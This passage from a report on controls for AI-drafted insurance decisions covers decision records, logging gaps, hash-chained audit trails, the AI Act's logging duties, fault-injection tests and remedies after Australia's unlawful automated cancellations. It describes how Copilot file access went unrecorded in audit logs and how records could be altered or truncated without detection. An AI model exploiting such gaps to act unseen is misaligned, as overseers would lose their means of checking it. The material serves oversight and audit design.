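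The 15-to-none result follows almost directly from the design, since the comparison version could not recheck anything. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a program that rechecks the rules at payment could catch many of the same changes, but they did not test one. They also wrote the cases themselves and used no live model or working reviewers. Two of the four authors list email addresses at runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in controllers of this kind.

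The controller also depends on conditions an insurer would find hard to guarantee. Every payment has to pass through it, and every relevant event has to reach its log in time. Someone must list all the facts a decision depends on. If the insurer leaves the patient's plan off the list, an approval will remain in force after the plan changes. The controller also cannot detect a poor judgement by a reviewer who had all the right facts.

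Lapsed approvals return to the reviewers' queue. If 5% of the 400 full reviews lapse, the insurer has 20 cases a day to review again. At nine minutes each, these would take half the time it set aside for random checks. Showing reviewers only what has changed would be quicker, but they might then check the new fact and approve the old reasoning again without reading it.

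## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

The payment controller could recheck an approval only because it had stored the facts on which the approval was based. An appeals officer needs the same kind of stored facts when a patient appeals, often months after the decision. After the physiotherapy appeal, the insurer had to infer from a date which model version had written the draft, because the log did not include the version.

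### Three documents about one refusal

The insurer's software writes a *technical log*, with a line for each request to the model. A line might record that request 7f3a went out at 10:02:14 and that a reply of 640 tokens came back in 3.1 seconds. An engineer can use the log to find a slow server, but it doesn't show whether the reply refused physiotherapy.

A *decision record* contains everything the insurer used and did in one case: the documents, the rules, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the letter. It is for anyone who has to check the decision, such as an appeals officer, a court or a supervisor.

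The *explanation* gives the patient the outcome, the reason and the clause in words she can dispute, and leaves out most of the record. Members of US employer health plans can also ask for the documents relevant to their claim. These include material generated while the plan was deciding, even if nobody relied on it, so a draft that the reviewer rejected probably counts.

Organisations with large technical logs often mistakenly assume that they could assemble a decision record from them. Another mistake is to ask the model afterwards why it refused. Its answer will be plausible, but it is newly generated text and not evidence of what produced the original output.

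A decision record establishes the order of events but does not show that one caused another, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Even with a complete record, the insurer would still have had to compare the two model versions.

### How gaps arise

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists five logging gaps among other technical faults under the AI Act. The right-hand column gives an example of each at the invented insurer.

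| Gap | What is wrong | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| L-G1 Event coverage | The system never captures some kinds of event | The review screen saves the final decision but not the edits to the draft |
| L-G2 Log structure | Fields are missing, or nothing links an input to its output | The model's reply is on file without a case number |
| L-G3 Retention | The organisation deletes logs too early | A default setting deletes drafts after 30 days |
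| L-G4 Automated capture | People keep the log by hand, or the system logs only a sample | The software saves one draft in ten |
| L-G5 Traceability | Nothing links the log to a version of the system | The draft is on file without the model snapshot |

Saving one draft in ten is enough to measure average response times, but the insurer would then have no draft for nine out of ten patients who appeal.

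Records that nobody can link are nearly as bad as missing ones. Suppose the model's replies have no case number, so an investigator has to match them to cases by time. The insurer drafts 1,200 decisions in six hours, or about 3.3 a minute. If the two systems' clocks can differ by up to two minutes either way, about 13 replies fall within the four-minute window for each case. The remedy is to assign a case number when the request arrives, pass it through every step, and save the provider's request number beside it.

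Driouich and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus built a program that identifies gaps in completed compliance questionnaires. They tested it on 41 answers that two experts had labelled, covering nine AI systems. Its F1 score for identifying the exact gap was 0.831, against 0.533 for the best alternative, a general language model given a few examples. It scored 1.00 on retention, which it checks with ordinary code that compares the stated period with six months.

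There is very little evidence behind the logging results, because the published list of test cases shows only two of the five logging gaps, structure and retention, in one system each. The program also uses only what an organisation believes about its logs as input, not the logs themselves, so it could not find a gap that the organisation does not know about. Gaps in a supplier's log are often of that kind.

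### The missing file names in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents. Customers depend on Microsoft's audit log to see which files people have used through Copilot. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the software company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the log recording it. He describes the fault in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He found it by chance, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*.

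The affected files were in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's store for shared documents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* explains that the log had an entry for the conversation but omitted the file name. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* instead describes access without any log entry. The difference matters when designing a check, because counting entries might reveal a missing entry but could not reveal a missing file name.

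Korman reported the fault to Microsoft. According to the timeline in heise online's *AI assistant*, the company told him on 2 August that an update would follow on 17 August, and on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. Microsoft also declined to give the fault a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because it had rated the fault "important" and not "critical". Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had pointed out errors in the logging of AI file access at a security conference in August 2024, so the gap may have lasted a year or more.

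Most of this comes from Korman's own account, including what Microsoft told him about notifying customers. There is some independent evidence of the repair, since Office 365 for IT Pros ran a test after the fix and found the file details in the audit record. The OECD's entry on the fault, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, describes no specific harm, but a missing file name would make misuse hard to discover.

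A customer could have found the gap by using known files and looking for them in the log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a second gap found this way. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, performed administrative actions on a test assistant in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants. Microsoft says it logs these actions, but when the researchers searched the log 24 hours later, four kinds were missing: changes to sign-in settings, changes to monitoring settings, sharing the assistant and publishing it.

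Microsoft repaired all four by early October 2025, and Datadog's retest that month confirmed it. In November, two of the four were missing again, and the following March Datadog still found them logged inconsistently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog has a commercial interest in findings like this, but any customer can repeat the test.

The insurer could send a few invented requests through its system each week and check every field of the resulting records. It needs more than one because an intermittent fault may not appear in the record of a single request.

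### The record of one physiotherapy request

A patient on the Standard plan had a knee replaced on 9 February 2026 and has used twelve physiotherapy sessions this year. In September her doctor asks for six more. The model drafts a refusal, and the reviewer changes it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | PT-48213 |
| Time | Monday 14 September 2026: request 09:12, draft 09:14, sign-off 11:37, letter 15:00 |
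| Inputs | Doctor's letter, surgeon's report, plan details and a count of twelve sessions, all as they stood at 09:14 |
| Passages retrieved | PHY-4 with its exception PHY-4a, then two clauses on home nursing, in that order |
| Rule version | PHY-4, version 3 |
| Model snapshot | The dated identifier that the provider returned, with the provider's request number |
| Prompt version | Drafting instructions 12, part of configuration 41 |
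| Output | Full draft: refusal, because "the plan covers twelve sessions a year" |
| Checks fired | Clause exists: passed. Figures match the clause: passed. Sessions used: limit of twelve reached |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 7, authorised for physiotherapy |
| Change made | Refusal changed to approval under PHY-4a, because the operation was seven months ago |
| Decision issued | Approval of sessions 13 to 18, with the letter as posted |

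The record has to contain copies of the inputs, or links to versions that nobody can change. If it only links to the patient's current file, an appeals officer who opens that file in March will see the patient's new plan and a session count that has restarted from zero. The record needs only an identifier for the rule, provided the rule store keeps its old versions.

The model's draft and the final letter need separate fields. If the record held only the letter, it would show a correct approval, and the insurer would lose the evidence that the model had omitted an exception and the reviewer had caught the error. The record also lists the checks that passed, because otherwise they would look the same as checks that never ran.

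The insurer needs to keep a separate record of the care-programme score for every patient in each scoring run, including those not selected. The record would hold the input data, the version of the score, the result and the cut-off. Without it, the insurer could not later establish why a particular patient never got a call.

A complete record can still describe a wrong decision, as often happened in the version of Policy-as-Skill that checked its own records.

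### Why running the model again is no substitute

If the insurer saves only the inputs and the snapshot identifier, it usually can't recreate the draft when someone appeals. This is partly because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Many providers let customers turn this randomness down so that the model always takes the most likely token, but the result can still vary because of rounding.

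The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds each result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it stores 1,004 as 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. A model's computers keep more digits, but they perform billions of such sums, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows builds on that choice.

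The provider may also have changed a filter or its serving software since September, or retired the snapshot altogether.

Reruns are still useful for estimating what a version tends to do, which is how the insurer traced the fourteen-day limit. But even if nineteen out of twenty reruns produce an approval for the sessions, the original draft may have been a refusal, so the insurer has to save the original output. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At 1,200 records a day and 200 kilobytes a record, 250 working days produce 60 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

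### Capturing, storing and using the trail

Ojewale and colleagues divide a record-keeping system into three layers. In the *capture* layer, small programs called emitters record an event in a standard format whenever somebody trains, tests, deploys or uses a model. People use a form to add decisions, such as an approval or a temporary exemption from a control, with the reason and the scope. The *store* layer keeps the events in order and protects them against changes. In the *use* layer, auditors verify the trail, filter it to build a timeline and export the part they need as evidence.

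In one example, a bank's mortgage assistant gives a customer bad advice. Investigators could look up which version, instructions and approvals were in force at the time, but they would still have to interview staff to find out why the advice was wrong.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote an open-source version in Python. It can record a training run, an approval or a request to a model, and check the trail afterwards. They say adding it to existing software takes modest effort, but they report no measurements of speed or cost and no trial with auditors.

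The design would also need changes before the insurer could use it for appeals. Its shared fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment but not the case, so the insurer would have to add a case number as an extension, which the design allows. The component that records live requests saves a *hash* (a short code calculated from the text) of each request and reply, and can also save a preview. Someone with a copy of the draft can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine, but nobody can recover the draft from the hash.

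### Chaining the records together

In *append-only* storage, the software accepts new records but blocks edits and deletions of old ones. A reviewer who enters the wrong plan corrects it by adding a new record that refers to the first. An administrator with enough access can often get around this restriction, so it helps to link the records in a way that reveals tampering.

The Python version uses the hash function SHA-256, which turns any text into a code that people usually write as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The hash of each record covers both that record and the hash before it:

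hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record number *i*, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

To verify the chain, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning. If somebody changes record 700 of 1,188 from a refusal to an approval, its recalculated hash no longer matches the stored h₇₀₀. If they replace h₇₀₀ as well, record 701 fails instead, because its hash was calculated from the old h₇₀₀. If they remove record 700, record 701 also fails, because the record before it is now 699.

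A person who can rewrite the whole file can go on to recalculate every hash up to record 1,188. The insurer can guard against this by storing the latest hash where its own administrators cannot change it, such as with an outside auditor or a timestamping service.

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with the latest hash lodged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits or removes record 700 | Detected | Detected |
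| Somebody edits record 700 and recalculates all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| Somebody deletes the last 50 records | Missed | Detected |
| The system never writes a record | Missed | Missed |
| The system writes a false record | Missed | Missed |

Replaying the chain cannot rule out truncation, although Ojewale and colleagues claim that it lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the records. If someone removed the last 50 records, the first 1,138 would still form a valid chain. Their program reports how many events it checked, but an auditor can use that count to detect truncation only if they know how many events there should be. Ojewale and colleagues do mention outside timestamping and digital signatures as options for stronger protection.

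Lodging a hash every evening protects everything recorded up to then. An administrator could still rewrite the afternoon's records before the evening, so the insurer might lodge one every hour. The hash is 64 characters long and discloses no patient details.

### Counting letters against records

To find events that the system never wrote, the insurer needs a count from somewhere else. The company that prints and posts its letters reports 1,200 for Tuesday, and the record store contains 1,188 decision records. Subtraction gives 12, but the insurer should still match the two lists by case number, because

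letters − records = letters without a record − records without a letter

Every record matches a letter, so exactly 12 decisions, or 1% of the day's letters, have no record. At the same rate, the insurer would issue 3,000 unrecorded decisions in 250 working days. The matching is necessary because the difference between the number of letters and the number of records can understate the problem. If three of the records belonged to letters that never went out, 15 letters would lack a record, but the difference would still be 12.

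The pattern among the 12 helps to find the cause. If they all went out between 14:10 and 14:25, the record store was probably unavailable then. If they all came from one team, its staff may be writing letters outside the system (the F8 bypass described earlier). Employees can reconstruct some of the missing information from the posted letters and the provider's request numbers. They should label the result as a reconstruction and give the date it was written, since a record written on Thursday to look like Tuesday's would mislead anyone who relies on it.

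Counting records also does not show whether they are complete. Suppose 24 of the 1,188 records have no model snapshot. That leaves 1,164 complete records for 1,200 letters, or 97%. Microsoft's customers could have matched every Copilot event to a record without noticing that file names were missing, unless they also checked the fields.

The insurer can prevent most of these gaps by having the software write the record first, including the text of the letter, and having the posting system print letters only from complete records. If the printer then fails, the insurer has a record without a letter, which is easy to find and repair. But no letters go out while the record store is down, and some requests have a 72-hour deadline. For urgent cases, staff need paper forms, numbered so that a missing one shows up in the next count.

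### The AI Act's logging duties

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs for high-risk systems. They share the postponed start dates of the Act's other high-risk duties.

| Article | Who | Duty | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime | None given |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control | Appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
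| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control | The same |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. Banks and other financial institutions with record-keeping duties under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the records that law requires.

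Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks and significant changes and monitor the system in use. Driouich and colleagues treat six fields as mandatory, including the operator and any risk flags. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 does not list them. Their retention check is too lenient, because a system passes if it keeps its logs for six months, even when its purpose calls for longer.

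Six months would be too short for the insurer. A member of a US employer health plan has at least 180 days to appeal after receiving a refusal. If the letter takes four days to arrive and the patient appeals on the last day, the appeal is made 184 days after the decision, and the log may be gone before anyone reads it against the appeal. The Act's minimum of six calendar months is 181 to 184 days, but by default Microsoft keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. A deployer that relied on those logs for a high-risk system would have to export them or arrange longer storage.

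In May 2026, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released a draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment. It would require a provider whose system could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, though the text may still change. This requirement suits the care-programme score well, since a patient whom the score wrongly passes over may not become seriously ill for years.

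The draft also defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it still matched the approved version. An appeals officer needs more detail than this to reconstruct the decision about one patient. An insurer could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to answer an appeal.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

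Two principles of the General Data Protection Regulation conflict with this. *Data minimisation* limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and *storage limitation* allows it to be kept in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The insurer's records contain health data, which the regulation protects more strictly. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the regulation, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they were still under negotiation in August 2026.

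Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than raw text and removing sensitive content. That works for an engineer's log, but not for a decision record. If the doctor's letter mentioned that the patient lives in a hostel, that detail may have influenced the draft, and an investigator with a redacted letter could not find out. Removing unnecessary details before the model receives the letter is better, because the insurer can then save the exact text the model received, and the draft is less likely to be biased.

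Different documents can have different retention periods. The insurer might keep technical logs for seven months and full decision records until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed. After that, it could keep figures for comparing groups, without names or case numbers. A lender in the United States has less choice, because Regulation B sets how long it must keep applications.

Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the insurer destroys the key and every backup of it. The unreadable text stays in place, so the chain can still be verified. Deleting the text and keeping a separate hash of each field would be unsafe, because some fields have few possible values. Anyone could hash every diagnosis code in a published list and see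 which one matched.

The records also contain information about the reviewers, including how long they spent on each case. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to surveil workers and also want access to the trail to be logged. A manager who used sign-off times to rank reviewers by speed would repeat the mistake Cigna made with its scorecard.

Detailed records can create legal work too. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a log of the files Copilot consulted could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand those files. Some organisations may respond by keeping fewer records, but deleting relevant records can be unlawful once a dispute has begun or is likely. The insurer's deletion program therefore has to skip any case under appeal, and the appeals team has to mark those cases on the day the appeal arrives.

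## Testing the controls together and correcting past decisions

Each of the insurer's controls can pass its own test and still fail in use, because they all rely on the same ten reviewers and several read the same rule store. Most of the incidents Telukunta and colleagues classified involved more than one layer of control. Lending components that each passed a fairness check could still produce unequal results when combined.

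### An update that passes every test

Suppose the insurer replaces a retiring snapshot with a new version that meets every written requirement but words its drafts a little differently. The old version copied "twelve sessions" from the clause, while the new one sometimes writes "a dozen". The drafts are correct, but the insurer tuned its policy checker on the old wording, so the checker now wrongly flags 10% of good drafts instead of 5%.

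- False flags before the update: 0.05 × 1,188 = 59.4 a day
- False flags after it: 0.10 × 1,188 = 118.8 a day
- Extra review time: 59.4 × 9 minutes = 535 minutes a day

The review plan already used all 3,600 available minutes, and the extra flags raise the work to about 4,135 minutes, an overload of 15%. This assumes that none of the extra flags falls on a draft the reviewers would have read anyway. If three in ten do, the overload is about 10%.

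With the limit of 40 full reviews per person, the queue grows by 59 cases a day. On the fourth day it reaches half a day's work, which triggers the fallback. Without the limit, reviewers have less than eight minutes for each review. A manager might drop the 40 random checks, but that frees only 360 minutes. Reviewers also have more reason to dismiss flags, because the share of correct flags falls from 15% to 8%.

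None of the separate tests was wrong. The regression set tested the drafts, the checker's own test used drafts from the old model, and the review plan was based on 70 flags a day. The insurer could have found the problem by running the checker on the regression drafts from both versions. If the new version gets 440 cases right, a false-flag rate of 5% produces 22 false flags and a rate of 10% produces 44. The requirements for a new version should therefore include a limit on flags.

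Controls can also fail together when they rely on the same wrong information. If someone types "ten" instead of "twelve" in the record for PHY-4, the search fetches the wrong text and the model copies it. The checker finds that the figures match, and the reviewer sees the same wrong clause on the screen. The regression set also misses the error if the clause's owner took the expected answers from the store. Only comparing the record with the contract itself would reveal the error.

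### Planting one fault of each kind

The insurer can look for such failures by putting faults into a copy of the system. The copy has the same configuration, replays old requests with patients' names removed, and sends its letters to a folder instead of the printer. To save time, the test runs at a fifth of normal size, with 240 requests a day and two reviewers.

The first day has no planted fault, so the insurer can count the alarms that go off without one. On each of the next five days, someone outside the project team plants one fault. The reviewers know about the test but not which fault to expect. Before the test starts, the claims director signs a pass mark for each fault, because almost any delay can look acceptable afterwards. The table gives invented results.

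| Planted fault | Pass mark | Prevented? | Detected by whom, and how fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn rule: last year's ten-session limit returns to the store as if in force | No letter cites it | No, three letters cited it | A reviewer who remembered the change, after 2 hours | Fail |
| Changed snapshot: another version answers under the old identifier | Alarm within 24 hours | No | Nightly regression run, after 14 hours | Pass |
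| Shifted referral threshold: referrals fall from 8% to 6% | Alarm before the nurses get the list | No | Nobody that day | Fail |
| Surge: twice the usual requests | Nobody exceeds 40 full reviews, and the fallback starts within 30 minutes of its trigger | In part, since the limit held | Queue alarm at once, but the fallback started after 105 minutes | Fail |
| Stopped log: the record store is down for half an hour | No letter goes out without a complete record | Yes | Posting system, in under a minute | Pass |

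The checker missed the withdrawn rule because it compares drafts with the store, and the store was wrong. A nightly comparison of the store with the text its owners approved would fix that. The insurer's only control on the referral threshold was its regular comparison between groups, which might have taken weeks to show a change. A program can compare the live threshold with the approved one before each scoring run. During the surge, the only manager who could declare the fallback was in a meeting, so the insurer needs a deputy who can also declare it.

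With a 24-hour pass mark for a changed snapshot, the control can pass its test even if an untested model has produced up to 1,200 letters. The claims director, rather than the testers, should decide whether to accept that risk.

A single trial shows that a control can work and how long it takes, but gives little evidence of how often it works. Even if a control catches ten out of ten versions of a fault, its true catch rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. The insurer should also plant some faults in pairs. Five faults make ten pairs, and the most useful pairs combine faults that strain the same resource, such as a surge on the day the checker starts raising more flags.

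The six days cost twelve days of reviewers' time, enough for 480 full reviews.

### Tracing a fault to one stage

After a failed test, the insurer has to work out which part to repair. An evaluation of Hyperscribe, published in April 2026, shows that this is easier when a system works in separate stages. Hyperscribe is an AI agent that listens to a medical consultation and updates the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the evaluation and employs several of the researchers.

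In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain that Hyperscribe first turns audio into a transcript that labels the speakers, then turns the transcript into instructions, such as adding a diagnosis. The third stage fills in details and standard medical codes for each instruction. It receives very little of the patient's earlier record, so the model is less likely to fill gaps with old information. The fourth stage produces commands that change the record. With audit logging on, the system saves the prompts and replies from every stage.

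For the tests, twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, of which 736 came from real consultations. They also picked the best and worst of several notes for each case. A language model used the guides to score notes, and a guide counted only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was above the worst note's highest score. Each of seven versions of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, about 57,000 in all.

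The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, almost entirely in one step. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts, guardrails and data formats, all scored between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer foundation models and scored 94.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than their own engineering. The results are good evidence that such a test set can measure a change, but much weaker evidence that the team's cycle of feedback and repair caused the improvement. Individual notes still varied widely in the last three versions, so a high median does not rule out some very poor notes.

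In live use, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September 2025 to 30% in December. The comments numbered only 107 and came from early users who may have been unusually engaged, so they do not measure the error rate.

One clinician complained that the note attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The engineers traced this to vague instructions about speakers in the second stage's prompt, which they rewrote without redesigning the other stages. Complaints of this kind dropped to two. But the team also switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at recognising speakers, so it is unclear which change reduced the complaints.

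Shah and colleagues say the team did not have to revalidate the other stages. But their own procedure runs every change through the full set of cases before release, which is safer because each stage works on the previous stage's output. Separate logs also don't always show what caused an issue. Shah and colleagues list contamination between patients' data as one example of an issue under investigation, with the "root cause unclear".

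The insurer's system divides in a similar way. If the stored drafts are correct and the flags have doubled, the fault is probably in the checker. The insurer can repair the checker alone, but should then run all 500 regression cases through the whole system.

### Reviewing one failure without blame

After the insurer locates a fault, it still has to establish why nobody stopped it and decide who will change what. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from deaths and complications without blaming individuals. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, September 2026) adapts this method to errors and near misses involving clinical AI.

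A review has five steps: someone detects the event, staff fill in a standard report, the organisation preserves the evidence, a mixed group reviews the case, and someone tracks the corrective action. The clinician's report includes the model's input and output, what a safe answer would have been, and what happened next. Investigators add the model version, settings and logs. If these are missing, the reviewers continue and record the gap as a weakness to fix.

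The group then classifies the case in four parts. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor asks a model about refilling methotrexate for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's bottle is labeled for daily use, but the usual schedule is weekly, and daily use can be fatal. The model recommends refilling the prescription as labeled. The table applies the same four parts to the insurer's physiotherapy letter.

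| Part | Methotrexate | Physiotherapy letter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records and a wrong label | A clause that sets no deadline |
| Mechanism | The model trusts the label | A new model version adds a deadline, and the check confirms only that the clause exists |
| Effect on care | A dangerous recommendation | Three weeks without treatment |
| Corrective action | A program that checks how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review | A deadline check, and a regression test before each release |

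Each review ends with a named owner and a date for the corrective action. The review group should be independent of the people who build the AI or deal with its supplier.

No hospital has yet tested the method on real events. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases, and two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications. The clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The classifications are long descriptions rather than choices from a fixed list, so it is hard to tell what would have counted as disagreement. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing with other reviewers and at other institutions. The insurer could try it with few resources, but has no evidence yet that it reduces repeat failures.

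### Australia's unlawful cancellations

A review of one case may show that the same fault has affected many other people. *AI incident response plans*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adapts six stages from computer security: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. These stages deal mostly with the system, and none specifically covers reopening past decisions.

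Australia had to reopen almost a thousand past decisions made under its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which job seekers can lose their benefits if they miss appointments or other required activities. The computer system behind the framework applies coded rules and does not use a language model.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes software that nobody updated after the law changed. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The software still cancelled the payment automatically when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the final stage.

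Two agencies had quality checks, but both believed the amendment merely supported existing practice. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) tested the software against its business rules. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The insurer's wrong entry for PHY-4 would pass the insurer's checks for the same reason.

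By July 2024, the agencies had made 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Each person lost four weeks of income support and had to apply again. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

### Stopping, falling back and keeping the evidence

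Outside lawyers raised the problem with DEWR in September 2023, while advising on something else. DEWR had draft legal advice by March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had apparently passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it. A pause also has to cover every way the same harm can occur. Another 45 people then lost payments through automatic cancellations under a different section of the law, which DEWR did not pause until September.

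Suppose the invented fourteen-day limit led to 60 wrong refusals at the insurer in fifteen working days. Each day spent waiting for certainty would add about four more. The manager on duty should therefore be able to stop refusals on suspicion, but only the person who approves configurations should be able to restart them.

Stopping the whole system would create a backlog. If a decision takes fifteen minutes to write from scratch, ten reviewers can write 240 a day, a fifth of the requests received. A narrower response may be enough, such as holding every refusal that mentions a deadline or returning to the last approved configuration. If the whole system has to stop, the fallback process should handle urgent requests first and approve low-cost ones without review.

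Before anyone repairs anything, the insurer copies the current configuration, rule store and logs, and suspends automatic deletion. It also runs its comparison tests while the provider still offers the faulty snapshot.

### Finding everyone and deciding again

The insurer issued 7,200 refusals in those fifteen days. Most of the patients will not appeal, so the insurer has to find the wrong refusals in its own records. It runs the repaired deadline check on all the stored letters. The check flags 417, and reviewers confirm 60 of these. Reading the flagged letters at nine minutes each takes all ten reviewers slightly more than a full day.

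The check may have missed refusals whose only stated reason is that the request came "too late after surgery". Reviewers therefore read 300 of the other 6,783 letters, chosen at random. Even if they find no errors, up to about 67 wrong refusals could remain at the 95% confidence level. The insurer could read more letters, or write to everyone it refused in that period and offer a review on request.

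A different reviewer then decides each of the 60 cases again, using the documents and rules from the time of the original decision. Suppose 48 are now approved and 12 are still refused for a different, valid reason. Those 12 patients were originally given a false reason, so they need a corrected letter and a new appeal period.

DEWR and the Ombudsman disagreed about cases of this kind. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion lawfully, arguing that the compensation scheme requires an individual assessment of actual loss. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each on average.

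The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People had to produce old information to challenge a refusal of compensation, sometimes more than three years after the agencies' error. They also had to claim separately for other losses, such as the cost of borrowing. DEWR's first letter did not say when the cancellation had happened, and its final letter did not state the amount of compensation.

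The Ombudsman has the stronger argument because DEWR's test requires someone to guess how an official would have used a discretion that nobody considered at the time. Unusual losses may have to be assessed individually, but the agency could pay the missed benefit first and assess the rest afterwards. DEWR has since accepted the recommendations that concern it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

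The insurer's letter should give the date of the original decision, the error, the new outcome and any amount due. It should also ask about other losses, such as sessions the patient paid for. Money cannot make up for a knee that healed badly during the delay, so the insurer should also offer a prompt medical assessment.

### Reporting the incident and restarting

DEWR briefed the Ombudsman in late November 2024, but the Ombudsman thought DEWR should have done so around the time of the July pause. The Ombudsman's office handles complaints from people affected by such errors, and early notice helps it give them clear and consistent answers.

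Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, or ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. These duties should take practical effect when the postponed high-risk rules apply.

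The General Data Protection Regulation separately requires organisations to report personal data breaches within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Sending a refusal to the wrong patient would be a data breach, but a wrong refusal is not one in itself. An American insurer would need to check state insurance rules and its contracts with employers.

Before restarting the system, the insurer adds the physiotherapy request to the regression set, along with versions that vary the wording, treatment and deadline. It then reruns the whole set, because a repair can cause new errors. DEWR's fixes for two earlier software errors created a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 job seekers.

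DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* makes restarting conditional on the secretary being satisfied that the decision-making and the software will work as intended and within the law. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two of the paused powers, including the one behind the 45 later cancellations. It expects to resume the others in early 2027. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had asked the government not to restart, citing unresolved legal concerns and inadequate safeguards.

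### When the controls cost more than they save

The Australian government set aside A$44 million to repair the framework, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). That is about fifty times the compensation paid by December 2025, although the money also covers other faults. Testing costs less but still takes experts' time. Testing each new version of Hyperscribe cost about $3,600 in computing, and the clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring guides.

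The insurer can estimate how many requests it needs before AI saves any work. Suppose that eight people each spend 360 minutes a day maintaining the rule store, tests, checks and records. This work changes little with the number of requests.

break-even number of requests = daily minutes spent on controls / minutes saved per request

In this example, writing a decision by hand takes fifteen minutes, and the ten reviewers spend an average of three minutes per request with AI. The insurer saves twelve minutes per request, so it breaks even at 2,880 / 12 = 240 requests a day. At 1,200 requests a day, it saves the work of 32 people. But if every refusal needs a nine-minute review, AI saves only six minutes on each, and an insurer using AI for refusals alone would need 480 a day to break even. The insurer in the earlier example has 480 refusals a day, so it would save no staff time this way.

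The comparison covers errors as well as staff time, because people also make mistakes. The insurer can measure reviewers' error rate on the half-days when they decide requests without drafts. If the AI system with all its controls makes fewer wrong refusals, it may be worth using even if it saves no time.

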